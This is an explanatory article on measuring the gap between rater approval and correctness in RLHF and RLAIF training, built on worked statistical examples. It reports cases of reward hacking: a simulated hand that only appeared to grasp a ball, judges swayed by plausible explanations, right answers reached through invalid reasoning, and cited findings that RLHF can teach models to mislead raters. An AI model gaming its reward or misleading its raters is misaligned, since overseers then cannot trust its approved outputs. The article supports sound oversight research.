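# Measuring the gap between rater approval and correctness during AI training

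## How rater approval is used in training and why it can part from correctness

Developers usually train chatbots, coding assistants and similar AI models in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Then people or other models rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. The best-known version of the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as the principal way of fine-tuning AI models and calls positive feedback from people "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour".

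Raters sometimes approve wrong answers, so a model that learns from their approval may become more correct or only more convincing. The approval rate (the share of outputs that raters judge correct or good) can rise in either case.

### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained. A rater is any person or model whose verdict on an output helps train or evaluate the policy. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. First, the policy produces outputs and raters judge them, often by choosing the better of two. Second, developers train another model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments. Third, the policy generates many answers, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers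 more likely. In practice, developers repeat these steps several times or run all three at once.

The reward model is needed because people can't judge everything the policy does during training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues popularised the present form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, far more than people could feasibly watch. The raters, mostly contractors, therefore compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on the average pair, and the reward model scored everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. In one case, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do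 a backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of a rater's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

The reward model turns comparisons into scores by a simple rule. It assigns each clip a number $r$, and the two numbers together give a predicted probability that a rater will prefer clip A to clip B:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

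Equal scores predict an even split, and a one-point lead for A predicts that raters will prefer it about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, regardless of whether A is in fact better than B. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. That assumption accounts for slips in both directions, which tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but not for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction.

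With language models, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The policy is trained to maximise its average reward minus a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much its distribution of answers has changed from the starting model's. The penalty limits how far training can optimise the reward, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward.

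Increasingly, the rater is also a language model, called a judge, and the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a small Google model judged each solution to a mathematics problem eight times. The reward was the fraction of favourable votes, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75. There was no separate reward model, because the judge took little enough compute to run every time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that in RLAIF the policy learns from one model's approximation of human values, so the reward inherits that model's blind spots.

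Some tasks need no rater because a program can run unit tests on code or compare a final answer in mathematics with the known one. These rewards are called verifiable. They check less than they appear to, since a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

### Correctness, verdict and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people tend to conflate when they talk casually about "reward".

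The developer wants answers that are actually correct. Establishing whether an answer is correct typically takes an expert, sometimes several, working without a time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The best available record of whether an answer is correct is called a gold label.

Developers rely on human raters' verdicts because they are feasible to collect, usually from one person working under time pressure. Wen and colleagues note that raters take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

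Training directly increases the automatic reward, which is usually a rough approximation of the rater's verdict. The reward therefore has the rater's weaknesses as well as new ones.

An invented example shows how the three can diverge. Suppose a policy writes programs for 100 problems, and 50 are correct. Raters have ten minutes for each program, and they approve all of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The table lists four effects that training might then have.

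| What the policy learns | Correct programs | Programs raters approve | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (start of training) | 50 | 60 | 0.60 |
| To add long comments, which the reward model overrates and raters ignore | 50 | 60 | 0.75 |
| To handle the simple inputs that raters try, while still failing on rare ones | 50 | 75 | 0.75 |
| To repair rare faults that neither raters nor the reward model had noticed | 60 | 60 | 0.60 |
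| To repair faults that raters had noticed | 65 | 75 | 0.75 |

Long comments raise the reward but not correctness. When a policy repairs faults that raters hadn't noticed, correctness rises but the reward doesn't, so an observer who watched only the reward would conclude that training had achieved nothing. The reward also fails to separate the policy that repairs faults raters had noticed from the policy that handles only simple inputs. Both reach 75 approvals and a reward of 0.75, but the first gains 15 correct programs and the second gains none. Under the second policy, raters approve 25 of the 50 wrong programs, up from 10. Their false-positive rate has more than doubled, but nobody can compute it without knowing which programs are wrong.

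When the rater is a judge that supplies the reward directly, its verdict and the automatic reward are nearly the same number. A person's opinion of the output is a separate measure and may not agree with the judge's. A claim that "approval went up" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rater.

### The robot hand and the endless game of Pong

The 2017 work on simulated robots and games produced an early case of each kind of failure.

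In the better-known case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters judged it from flat video. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball so that, in OpenAI's words, it "only appeared to be grasping it". Reward and approval both rose, although the hand was not holding the ball. Training can produce this behaviour without any planning by the policy. At first the hand moves at random, and in some clips it happens to overlap the ball on the screen. Raters who cannot judge depth prefer those clips, the reward model learns that overlap predicts preference, and the policy produces more overlap. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, counts the hand among behaviours that simple algorithms found "more or less by accident".

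OpenAI addressed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. Raters could then see when a grasp had failed, and their verdicts became useful again. The account shows that approval can diverge from correctness with ordinary raters and an ordinary training method. But it is an anecdote with an animation and gives no count of how often raters approved a failed grasp, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

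The Pong case looks similar, but the fault lay in the reward model. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of what makes for good play. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. No viewer would have mistaken this for winning, but the reward model had not been trained on comparisons of such play. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changed fixed the problem.

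Collecting more comparisons would have made the robot hand worse, because raters who could not see depth would have kept preferring the hovering hand, and each new batch would have reinforced the reward model's error. A developer who sees the reward rise while quality does not improve therefore needs to know whether the raters would notice the problem, because the remedy depends on it.

### Reward hacking

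Both cases are instances of reward hacking, which means raising the training reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in its title for much the same thing, behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended result. This can happen without raters being fooled or even involved. The paper describes a boat-racing program that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same blocks and did not finish the race.

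Wang and colleagues, following earlier formal work, use the term only when true quality falls as the reward rises. The looser definition also covers a policy whose true quality stays the same, like the one in the table that learned to handle simple inputs.

A small piece of algebra from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to show why training finds these errors so reliably. There a judge scores answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the score is modelled as a sum:

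$$\text{judge's score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

A score can be modelled as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise varies from one reading to the next, so averaging many readings shrinks it. Bias, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that include assurances of correctness, remains after averaging. Training raises the total score, whether the increase comes from quality or bias. If exploiting bias is easier than improving quality, the policy will learn to exploit bias. A judge's bias may depend on how good the answer is, so real scores may not be a simple sum, but the same problem remains. Wang and colleagues describe it in terms of answers that receive the same reward. If a valid proof and a fabricated one earn the same score, training does not favour the valid one.

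Misleading a person is narrower than exploiting a reward, and Wen and colleagues argue that it is both harder to do and more harmful. The policy trains directly on the automatic reward and never sees the verdicts of the people who later evaluate it, so a trick that exploits the reward must also work on those people to mislead them. If it doesn't, they recognise the bad output and reject it, but they lose that protection if it does. Their experiment, with raters working under a time limit, tested whether ordinary training produces tricks that also mislead people.

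### When raters can no longer check the work

The white lines worked because the raters had trouble seeing the grasp properly, and a grasp is easy to recognise once it can be seen. Casper and colleagues class this kind of missing information as a tractable problem, along with mistakes that come from haste or boredom. They class two other problems as fundamental limits of the method: people judge difficult work badly even with full information and plenty of time, and people can be misled. As evidence of the first, they cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

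Bengio and colleagues, for example, imagine someone asking a model whether to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to a 75-year-old woman with high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, chronic kidney disease and a history of falls. The drug lowers her risk of stroke but raises her risk of internal bleeding. A rater without medical training can judge whether the answer is clear and sounds balanced, but can hardly judge whether it is right. Even an experienced doctor would need time and close attention to judge that.

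*AI Finds A Way* (2026) states that as models become more expert than their supervisors, people may be unable to judge whether what the models do is safe and correct. Above some level of ability, a policy might make errors that its raters cannot catch, and training on their approval would reward those errors along with the correct answers. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong optimiser can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed, so a reward that worked well enough for one generation of models may fail for the next.

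That point may not be close, and it may come at different times for different kinds of task. Recognising a good result is often easier than producing one, which is why people train on approval, and a rater can remain useful long after the policy becomes better at the task. Better displays or other models can also help raters, although Bengio and colleagues judge that present methods of AI assistance have limited reliability. How long checking stays easier than doing, and for which tasks, is an empirical question.

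Approval scores cannot show whether approval still tracks correctness. If raters have stopped noticing a certain kind of error, their verdicts will not reflect it, and the approval rate may even rise. Adding more raters of the same kind does not help, because they would miss the same errors. In a case Kenton and colleagues report, where a judge did the rating, the reward kept rising during training while the share of correct solutions fell. They could detect the fall only because they had reference answers to the problems. Without such answers, they note, a developer cannot tell when reward hacking begins or which checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from some point in training) is best to keep.

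Measuring the gap therefore requires a second measurement that does not depend on the raters. Gold labels can provide it if they come from a source that does not share the raters' blind spots, such as a known answer or a much longer examination by experts, and if they stay out of the training reward. If the labels were part of the reward, the policy would learn to satisfy whatever produced them, and another independent measurement would be needed to check the result.

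Measuring the gap between approval and correctness requires gold labels, but people most want to rely on raters for tasks that have none. Kenton and colleagues note that where labels are plentiful, a developer would simply train on them. Researchers therefore choose tasks with known answers, withhold those answers from both the raters and the training reward, and use them only to mark the results. Kenton and colleagues did this with competition-style mathematics and a judge weaker than the policy. Wen and colleagues used programming problems and questions about long passages, and gave their human raters only a few minutes for each.

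## Measures of the gap between approval and correctness

Each output that has both a rater's verdict and a gold label falls into one of four groups. Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs, 600 of them correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct outputs and 30% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters approve | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| Raters reject | 60 | 280 | 340 |
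| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Statisticians call this a confusion table. Apart from the size of the sample, three proportions determine everything in it:

- $c$ is the share of outputs that are correct, here 60%.
- The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that raters approve, here 90%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that raters approve, here 30%.

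### From the table to the approval gap

Raters approve some correct outputs and some wrong ones, so the approval rate is

$$\text{approval} = c \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-c)\cdot \text{FPR}$$

Subtracting the share correct, $c$, gives the approval gap:

$$\text{approval gap} = (1-c)\cdot \text{FPR} - c\,(1-\text{TPR})$$

The gap is the share of outputs that are wrong but approved, minus the share that are correct but rejected. In the example it is 12% minus 6%, or 6 percentage points. Because the two kinds of mistake cancel out, a gap of zero doesn't mean that raters judge well. If the raters in the example approved only 80% of the correct outputs, the gap would be zero, but they would still misjudge 240 outputs in 1,000.

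The gap is largest when raters approve everything. TPR and FPR are then both 1, and the gap equals $1-c$. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives this limit and compares it with the gaps measured for trained policies. One policy answered about 21% of its problems correctly, so the limit was 0.79, and the gap reached 0.74. On a task where the policy started at 89% correct, the gap was slightly negative. A small gap on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the raters are good, since a policy that is right 95% of the time can't produce a gap above 0.05 with any raters.

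Now suppose training leaves 600 outputs correct but raises the FPR to 50%. Raters approve 740 outputs, and the gap grows to 14 points. If training also improves the policy so that 800 outputs are correct, raters approve 820 and the gap is only 2 points. This gap is smaller than at the start, even though raters now approve half of the wrong outputs instead of 30%.

By the end of training, the raters catch a smaller share of errors than they did at the start, but the policy's improvement masks this. The policy produces fewer wrong outputs, so the raters approve fewer of them (100, compared with 120 at the start), and someone who relied on the raters would be slightly better off. The raters' overall accuracy, meaning the share of their verdicts that match the gold label, doesn't show the change either, because it is 82% at both the start and the end.

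A rise in approval can be split into the part that comes from better outputs and the part that comes from worse checking. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) shows that if the raters' TPR and FPR stay fixed, the change in the approval rate equals the change in the share of correct outputs multiplied by TPR − FPR. Here that factor is 0.6, so the policy's 20-point improvement would have raised approval by 12 points if those rates had stayed fixed. Approval rose by 16 points, from 66% to 82%. The other 4 points come from wrong outputs that the raters would have rejected at the start.

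The same algebra run backwards gives an estimate of correctness from approval alone:

$$c = \frac{\text{approval} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

A study that uses this formula needs fresh gold labels at each checkpoint it measures. If it measures the raters only once, before training, the correction fails when training changes how often they approve wrong outputs. In the case where approval reached 74% and correctness stayed at 60%, the starting rates would give an estimate of 73% correct.

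### Leniency and lost discrimination

Raters may approve more wrong outputs because they have become more willing to approve any output, or worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes these causes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, and remedies designed for that cause would fail if the inspectors were losing the ability to see the faults.

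In the theory's simplest form, each output leaves the rater with an impression of how correct it looks, which is treated as a number. Correct outputs produce higher numbers on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater approves any output whose number is above a cut-off, called the criterion. Discrimination is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations and written $d'$ ("d-prime"). Leniency is the position of the criterion, written $k$ here because $c$ already stands for the share correct. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives both in compact form:

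$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}), \qquad k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})\right]$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.9)=1.28$. A $d'$ of zero means raters can't tell the groups apart, and a negative $k$ means they lean towards approval. At the start of the example, $d'$ is 1.81 and $k$ is −0.38. The tutorial in WISE's *Signal Detection* works through the same two rates.

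The next table keeps the policy at 600 correct outputs and shows three ways for the FPR to rise from 30% to 50%.

| | TPR | FPR | $d'$ | $k$ | Approved | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 660 | 6.0 points |
| Raters become more lenient only | 96% | 50% | 1.81 | −0.90 | 779 | 17.9 points |
| Raters lose discrimination only | 78% | 50% | 0.76 | −0.38 | 665 | 6.5 points |
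| TPR stays at 90% | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 740 | 14.0 points |

In this example, the gap hardly changes when raters become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones (discrimination) and nothing else changes, because they reject more correct outputs while approving more wrong ones. An increase in leniency alone nearly triples the gap. Reporting only the gap could therefore hide a severe loss of discrimination.

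The remedies differ too. Raters who have only become lenient can go back to approving 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones by applying a stricter standard. If raters whose $d'$ has fallen to 0.76 brought their FPR back to 30%, they would approve only 59% of correct outputs. Graded scores from lenient raters can still guide training, since they separate correct outputs from wrong ones as clearly as before. Yes-or-no verdicts become less useful for training as lenient raters get closer to approving everything.

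In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that judges can become much more lenient without a clear change in how well they distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They asked 14 judges whether answers to questions about images were correct, showing the same answers with and without a short supporting explanation. Explanations cut the average rejection rate from 42% to about 30% for wrong answers and from 23% to about 13% for correct ones. The criterion moved clearly towards approval, while average $d'$ showed no clear change. The judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and for one judge it rose.

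The shift can also be toward rejection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five judges restaurant recommendations with or without accounts of how an assistant had supposedly checked them. Longer accounts made some judges more suspicious. The most affected judge rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most detailed one. As a group, the judges still caught nearly every error. They could always see the evidence against each wrong recommendation, so this result doesn't carry over to errors that raters can't easily find.

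Such studies can define the same terms in opposite ways, so comparing their results requires checking the definitions. Cai and colleagues count approving a correct answer as a hit, whereas Chen and colleagues count rejecting a flawed one as a hit. A negative criterion therefore means leniency in the first paper and severity in the second, and a "false alarm" is a wrong approval in the first and a wrong rejection in the second.

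Researchers often measure discrimination with the simpler difference TPR − FPR, also called Youden's J. Zhou does this, and Collot and colleagues recommend J, or the equivalent balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and 1 − FPR), for choosing judges. J doesn't require assuming normal curves, but Stanislaw and Todorov point out that it still mixes discrimination with leniency. In the table, J falls from 0.60 to 0.46 when the only change is that raters become more lenient.

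The weakness of $d'$ is that it separates the two only if the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, which yes-or-no verdicts can't test. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses a version that allows unequal spread. If $s$ is the spread for wrong outputs divided by the spread for correct ones, then

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,\left[z(\text{TPR}) - s\cdot z(\text{FPR})\right]$$

which equals $d'$ when $s=1$. Estimating $s$ requires graded ratings.

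Both measures also fail when raters approve all or none of a group of outputs, because $z$ is then infinite. The usual fix, which Chen and colleagues apply, is to add half an output to each cell of the confusion table. The result then depends on the sample size. Raters who approve all of 50 correct outputs get a $z$ of 2.33, while raters who approve all of 500 get 3.09.

### Graded confidence and the ROC curve

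Raters can say how sure they are as well as whether they approve. Cai and colleagues used four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked people for an answer and a confidence rating on a five-point scale. Repeated verdicts from a judge also give a scale. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes into a reward that can take nine values.

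A graded scale offers several possible cut-offs for approval. Counting only "definitely correct" as approval gives one pair of TPR and FPR, and also counting "probably correct" gives another pair at a more lenient cut-off. Plotting TPR against FPR for every cut-off produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination without choosing a cut-off or assuming normal curves. It is 0.5 for raters who guess and 1 for raters who always score correct outputs above wrong ones.

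Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain that the area is the chance that the rater scored two items in the right order when one is drawn at random from each group, with ties counted as half. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. The area was 0.89 with a standard error of 0.03, so even a hundred rated items leave a good deal of uncertainty. Under the equal-spread model, the area can be calculated directly from $d'$. It is about 0.90 at the start of the 1,000-output example and 0.82 once the FPR has risen to 50% with TPR unchanged.

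The area has the opposite fault to the approval gap because it doesn't measure leniency. If training raised every output's score by the same amount, raters with a fixed cut-off might approve almost everything, but the area would not change. It also gives weight to cut-offs that nobody would use.

Confidence can be well calibrated without separating correct outputs from wrong ones. Calibration means that when a rater is 80% confident, the rater is right about 80% of the time. A rater who is 60% confident about every output, in a sample where 60% are correct, is perfectly calibrated but has an area under the ROC curve of 0.5. Shi and colleagues found a milder form of this when they rescaled AI models' stated confidence. Better calibration didn't necessarily identify more errors, because rescaling mostly preserves the order of the confidence scores.

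When raters grade quality rather than confidence, the natural counterpart of the approval gap is the average rater score minus the average gold score. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines this difference for answers that a judge marks against a ten-item checklist, and calls it "leniency". In signal detection terms, however, the difference depends on the judge's discrimination as well as its criterion.

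### Pairwise preferences

Much training relies on raters choosing the better of two outputs, which gives no approval rate. Among pairs with one correct and one wrong output, however, the share in which raters prefer the correct one plays the same role as the area under the ROC curve, by Hanley and McNeil's result. Leniency does not affect this share, because raters must pick one output. A habit of favouring the output shown first can bias it instead, but researchers can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

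The equivalence assumes that seeing two outputs side by side doesn't change how raters judge each one, which may not be true. Kenton and colleagues hoped that a judge comparing two solutions would be harder to exploit than one scoring a single solution, but in a preliminary test the policy exploited the comparing judge faster.

Many pairs also contain no information about correctness, because both outputs are right or both are wrong. If two outputs are drawn independently from a policy that is right 60% of the time, both are correct in 36% of pairs and both are wrong in 16%. Raters still choose one, and training rewards whatever made them prefer it. When both are wrong, they may prefer one only because it sounds more convincing.

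A study that compares a new checkpoint with an old one can compute a gap from win rates. With ties counted as half, the gold labels favour the new checkpoint in

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}}{2}$$

of pairs. If both checkpoints are right 60% of the time, that is 50%. If raters nonetheless prefer the new one in 65% of pairs, the extra 15 points come from something other than correctness. It could be misleading polish, but it could also be a clearer explanation of the same answer, so this gap is harder to interpret than one based on verdicts about correctness.

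### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and gold labels when each is coded as 0 or 1. Write TP for correct outputs that raters approve, FN for correct outputs they reject, FP for wrong outputs they approve and TN for wrong outputs they reject. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{\text{approved}\cdot\text{rejected}\cdot\text{correct}\cdot\text{wrong}}}$$

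The four numbers under the root are the row and column totals of the confusion table. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking in their experiment as a fall in the judge's MCC over training. They chose MCC because it uses all four cells, responds to both false positives and false negatives, and is less distorted than accuracy when one group is much larger than the other.

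Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, rewrite it in a form that shows its main drawback for this purpose:

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-c)}{a\,(1-a)}}$$

where $a$ is the approval rate. The coefficient depends on how many outputs are correct as well as on how well raters judge them. Suppose the raters keep their starting rates of 90% and 30% while the policy improves from 60% to 95% correct. MCC falls from 0.62 to 0.39. On Kenton and colleagues' definition that would count as reward hacking, although the policy has become much better and the raters haven't changed. The problem is probably small in their own experiment, where accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. With rates like those in the example, MCC barely responds to changes in that range.

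Statisticians disagree about which summary is best. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, favour MCC, which is high only if raters do well on both groups and both their approvals and their rejections can be trusted. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* favours the area because it is steadier as the mix of the two groups varies. There is a good case for using MCC to decide whether to rely on a particular set of approvals. But training changes the mix from one checkpoint to the next, and a measure that moves with the mix can't show whether the raters are doing worse, so the area is better suited to comparing raters' performance across checkpoints.

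### The fooled fraction

Some raters approve many wrong outputs before training begins, which leaves less room for the FPR to rise. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, allows for this by dividing the rise by the largest rise possible:

$$\text{fooled fraction} = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate at step 0, before training against the judge begins. The result is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if raters approve every wrong output. Wang's judges give graded scores, so the cut-off for approval has to be chosen. It is set at step 0 so that the judge approves 80% of correct outputs, and it stays there throughout training.

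In the 1,000-output example, a rise in FPR from 30% to 50% gives a fooled fraction of 0.29. The formula leaves out TPR, so all three cases in the earlier table with an FPR of 50% give the same figure. The measure therefore cannot distinguish raters becoming more lenient overall from raters becoming worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. A high value also does not prove that any particular error has become more convincing, because training may have fixed the errors that raters used to catch and left the ones they always missed.

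Dividing by the room available also hides the raters' absolute error rate. One of Wang's judges started with an FPR of 16% and settled at a fooled fraction of 0.37, which means approving 47% of wrong outputs. For a judge that started with an FPR of 55%, the same fooled fraction would mean approving 72%. Cai and colleagues make a similar objection to the "flip rate", the share of correct rejections that turn into approvals. A judge that reverses 40 of 80 correct rejections gets the same score as one that reverses 2 of 4.

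### Which measures to report together

The next table applies the measures to the 1,000-output example. TPR is 90% throughout, and the area is calculated from $d'$.

| Measure | 600 correct, FPR 30% | 600 correct, FPR 50% | 800 correct, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 66% | 74% | 82% |
| Approval gap | 6 points | 14 points | 2 points |
| Rater accuracy | 82% | 74% | 82% |
| Share of approved outputs that are wrong | 18% | 27% | 12% |
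| TPR − FPR | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| $d'$ | 1.81 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Criterion $k$ | −0.38 | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| MCC | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Fooled fraction | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The essential data to publish are the four counts in each checkpoint's confusion table. Readers can use them to calculate every measure above except an area based on graded ratings. Chicco and colleagues prefer MCC but accept that no single number can replace the full table, because the table holds three independent proportions.

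A study should report the share correct, TPR and FPR separately, alongside the approval gap. The gap is how far approval overstates correctness on that task at that point in training, and it can be explained from the three proportions. To separate leniency from a reduced ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, the study should also report the criterion and either $d'$ or, if raters gave graded verdicts, the area under the ROC curve, which is preferable because it relies on fewer assumptions. MCC and the fooled fraction are useful for comparison with papers that report them, but neither is sufficient on its own.

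Each of these figures needs a margin of error, and for the FPR the margin depends on the number of wrong outputs, not on the size of the whole sample. If the outputs are independent, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{FPR}\,(1-\text{FPR})}{\text{number of wrong outputs}}}$$

If raters approve half of 200 wrong outputs, the false positive rate is 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the policy improves until only 50 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and the rate stays at 50%, the standard error doubles to 7 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%. The interval is wider still when the sample includes several answers to the same problem, because those answers aren't independent. A study of a policy that is expected to improve therefore has to base its sample size on the number of errors likely to remain at the last checkpoint.

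## Tasks with known right answers

All of these measures treat the gold label as the truth, but a label records only whether an output passed a particular check. The choice of check can change a study's results considerably. For tasks with settled answers, researchers can choose from five main kinds of check.

| Source of the label | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The final answer matches the recorded one | Whether the reasoning is valid, and whether the recorded answer is right |
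| Unit tests | The program gives the expected results on the inputs tried | How it behaves on other inputs, and how well written it is |
| Formal proof checker | Every step follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem |
| Untimed expert consensus | Several specialists agree after careful study | Mistakes that specialists share, and questions that divide them |
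| Planted errors | The output contains a specific, known error | Whether a trained policy makes errors of that kind |

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

An answer key is easy to apply, but it checks only the final answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Four people then studied solutions that ended in the right answer and sorted the invalid ones by fault. The most common fault, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that its conditions held, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out that $x$ is zero. Another 21 cases contained a "miracle step", where the right answer suddenly appears after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

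The model could often reach the answer without a derivation. When Mang and colleagues made it answer without showing its working, its 64 most likely answers included the right one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. They consider memory of the training data a likely contributor. The comparison covers few cases, but it fits the idea that when a derivation is failing, the model can jump to an answer it already had.

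Stronger models also reached right answers through invalid reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which all of their small model's right answers had come from bad reasoning. The reasoning was invalid in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers to these questions, and in 12 of the 25 from o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The rates are probably lower on ordinary problems, which aren't selected for having produced bad reasoning.

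An answer key is a fair label only if the study asked raters whether the final answer was right. Suppose the key marks 600 of 1,000 solutions as correct, but 100 of those have invalid reasoning. If the study asked whether each solution was sound, a careful rater would reject those 100, and the confusion table would record 100 wrong rejections. A careless rater who approved them would get a better score.

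### Code that passes its tests

Unit tests have a similar weakness. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI models, four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Maintainers decide which proposed changes, called pull requests or PRs, a project accepts. The patches were for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software faults. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for how often they reject good work by people.

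Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which doesn't make them incorrect. Passing the tests is too generous a definition of correctness, but requiring a maintainer's acceptance is too strict for a study of whether raters notice faults. METR recorded the reason for each rejection, so readers can separate the incorrect patches from those rejected for other reasons. METR also points out that, unlike human developers, the models had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and that the newest model in the study dated from 2025. An earlier METR comparison used one model and 18 tasks, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Those tasks were much larger, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

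METR's appendix uses the term "false positive rate" for its figures on passing patches. That rate divides by the number of passing patches, whereas the FPR defined above divides by the number of wrong outputs, so the two shouldn't be compared.

Tests can also reject good work. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Some have tests that require details the task description never mentions, so they fail working programs. Others have tests that check too little and pass incomplete programs. Human engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks had these lax tests, while a review led by AI agents found 4.1%. Lax tests are the more worrying fault when the aim is to measure raters, because they count wrong outputs as correct,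 so raters who approve those outputs appear to have judged well.

### Proof checkers and expert panels

A formal proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions, which leaves almost no room for dispute about the proof itself. But someone still has to translate the problem into formal language, and a correct proof of a mistranslated statement doesn't answer the original question. The checker also verifies only the formal proof, while raters usually read an explanation in ordinary language, which may contain its own errors.

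A proof checker can verify proofs too long for any expert to read. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Referees couldn't check all the computer calculations it relied on, but Hales's Flyspeck project finished a formal verification in 2014.

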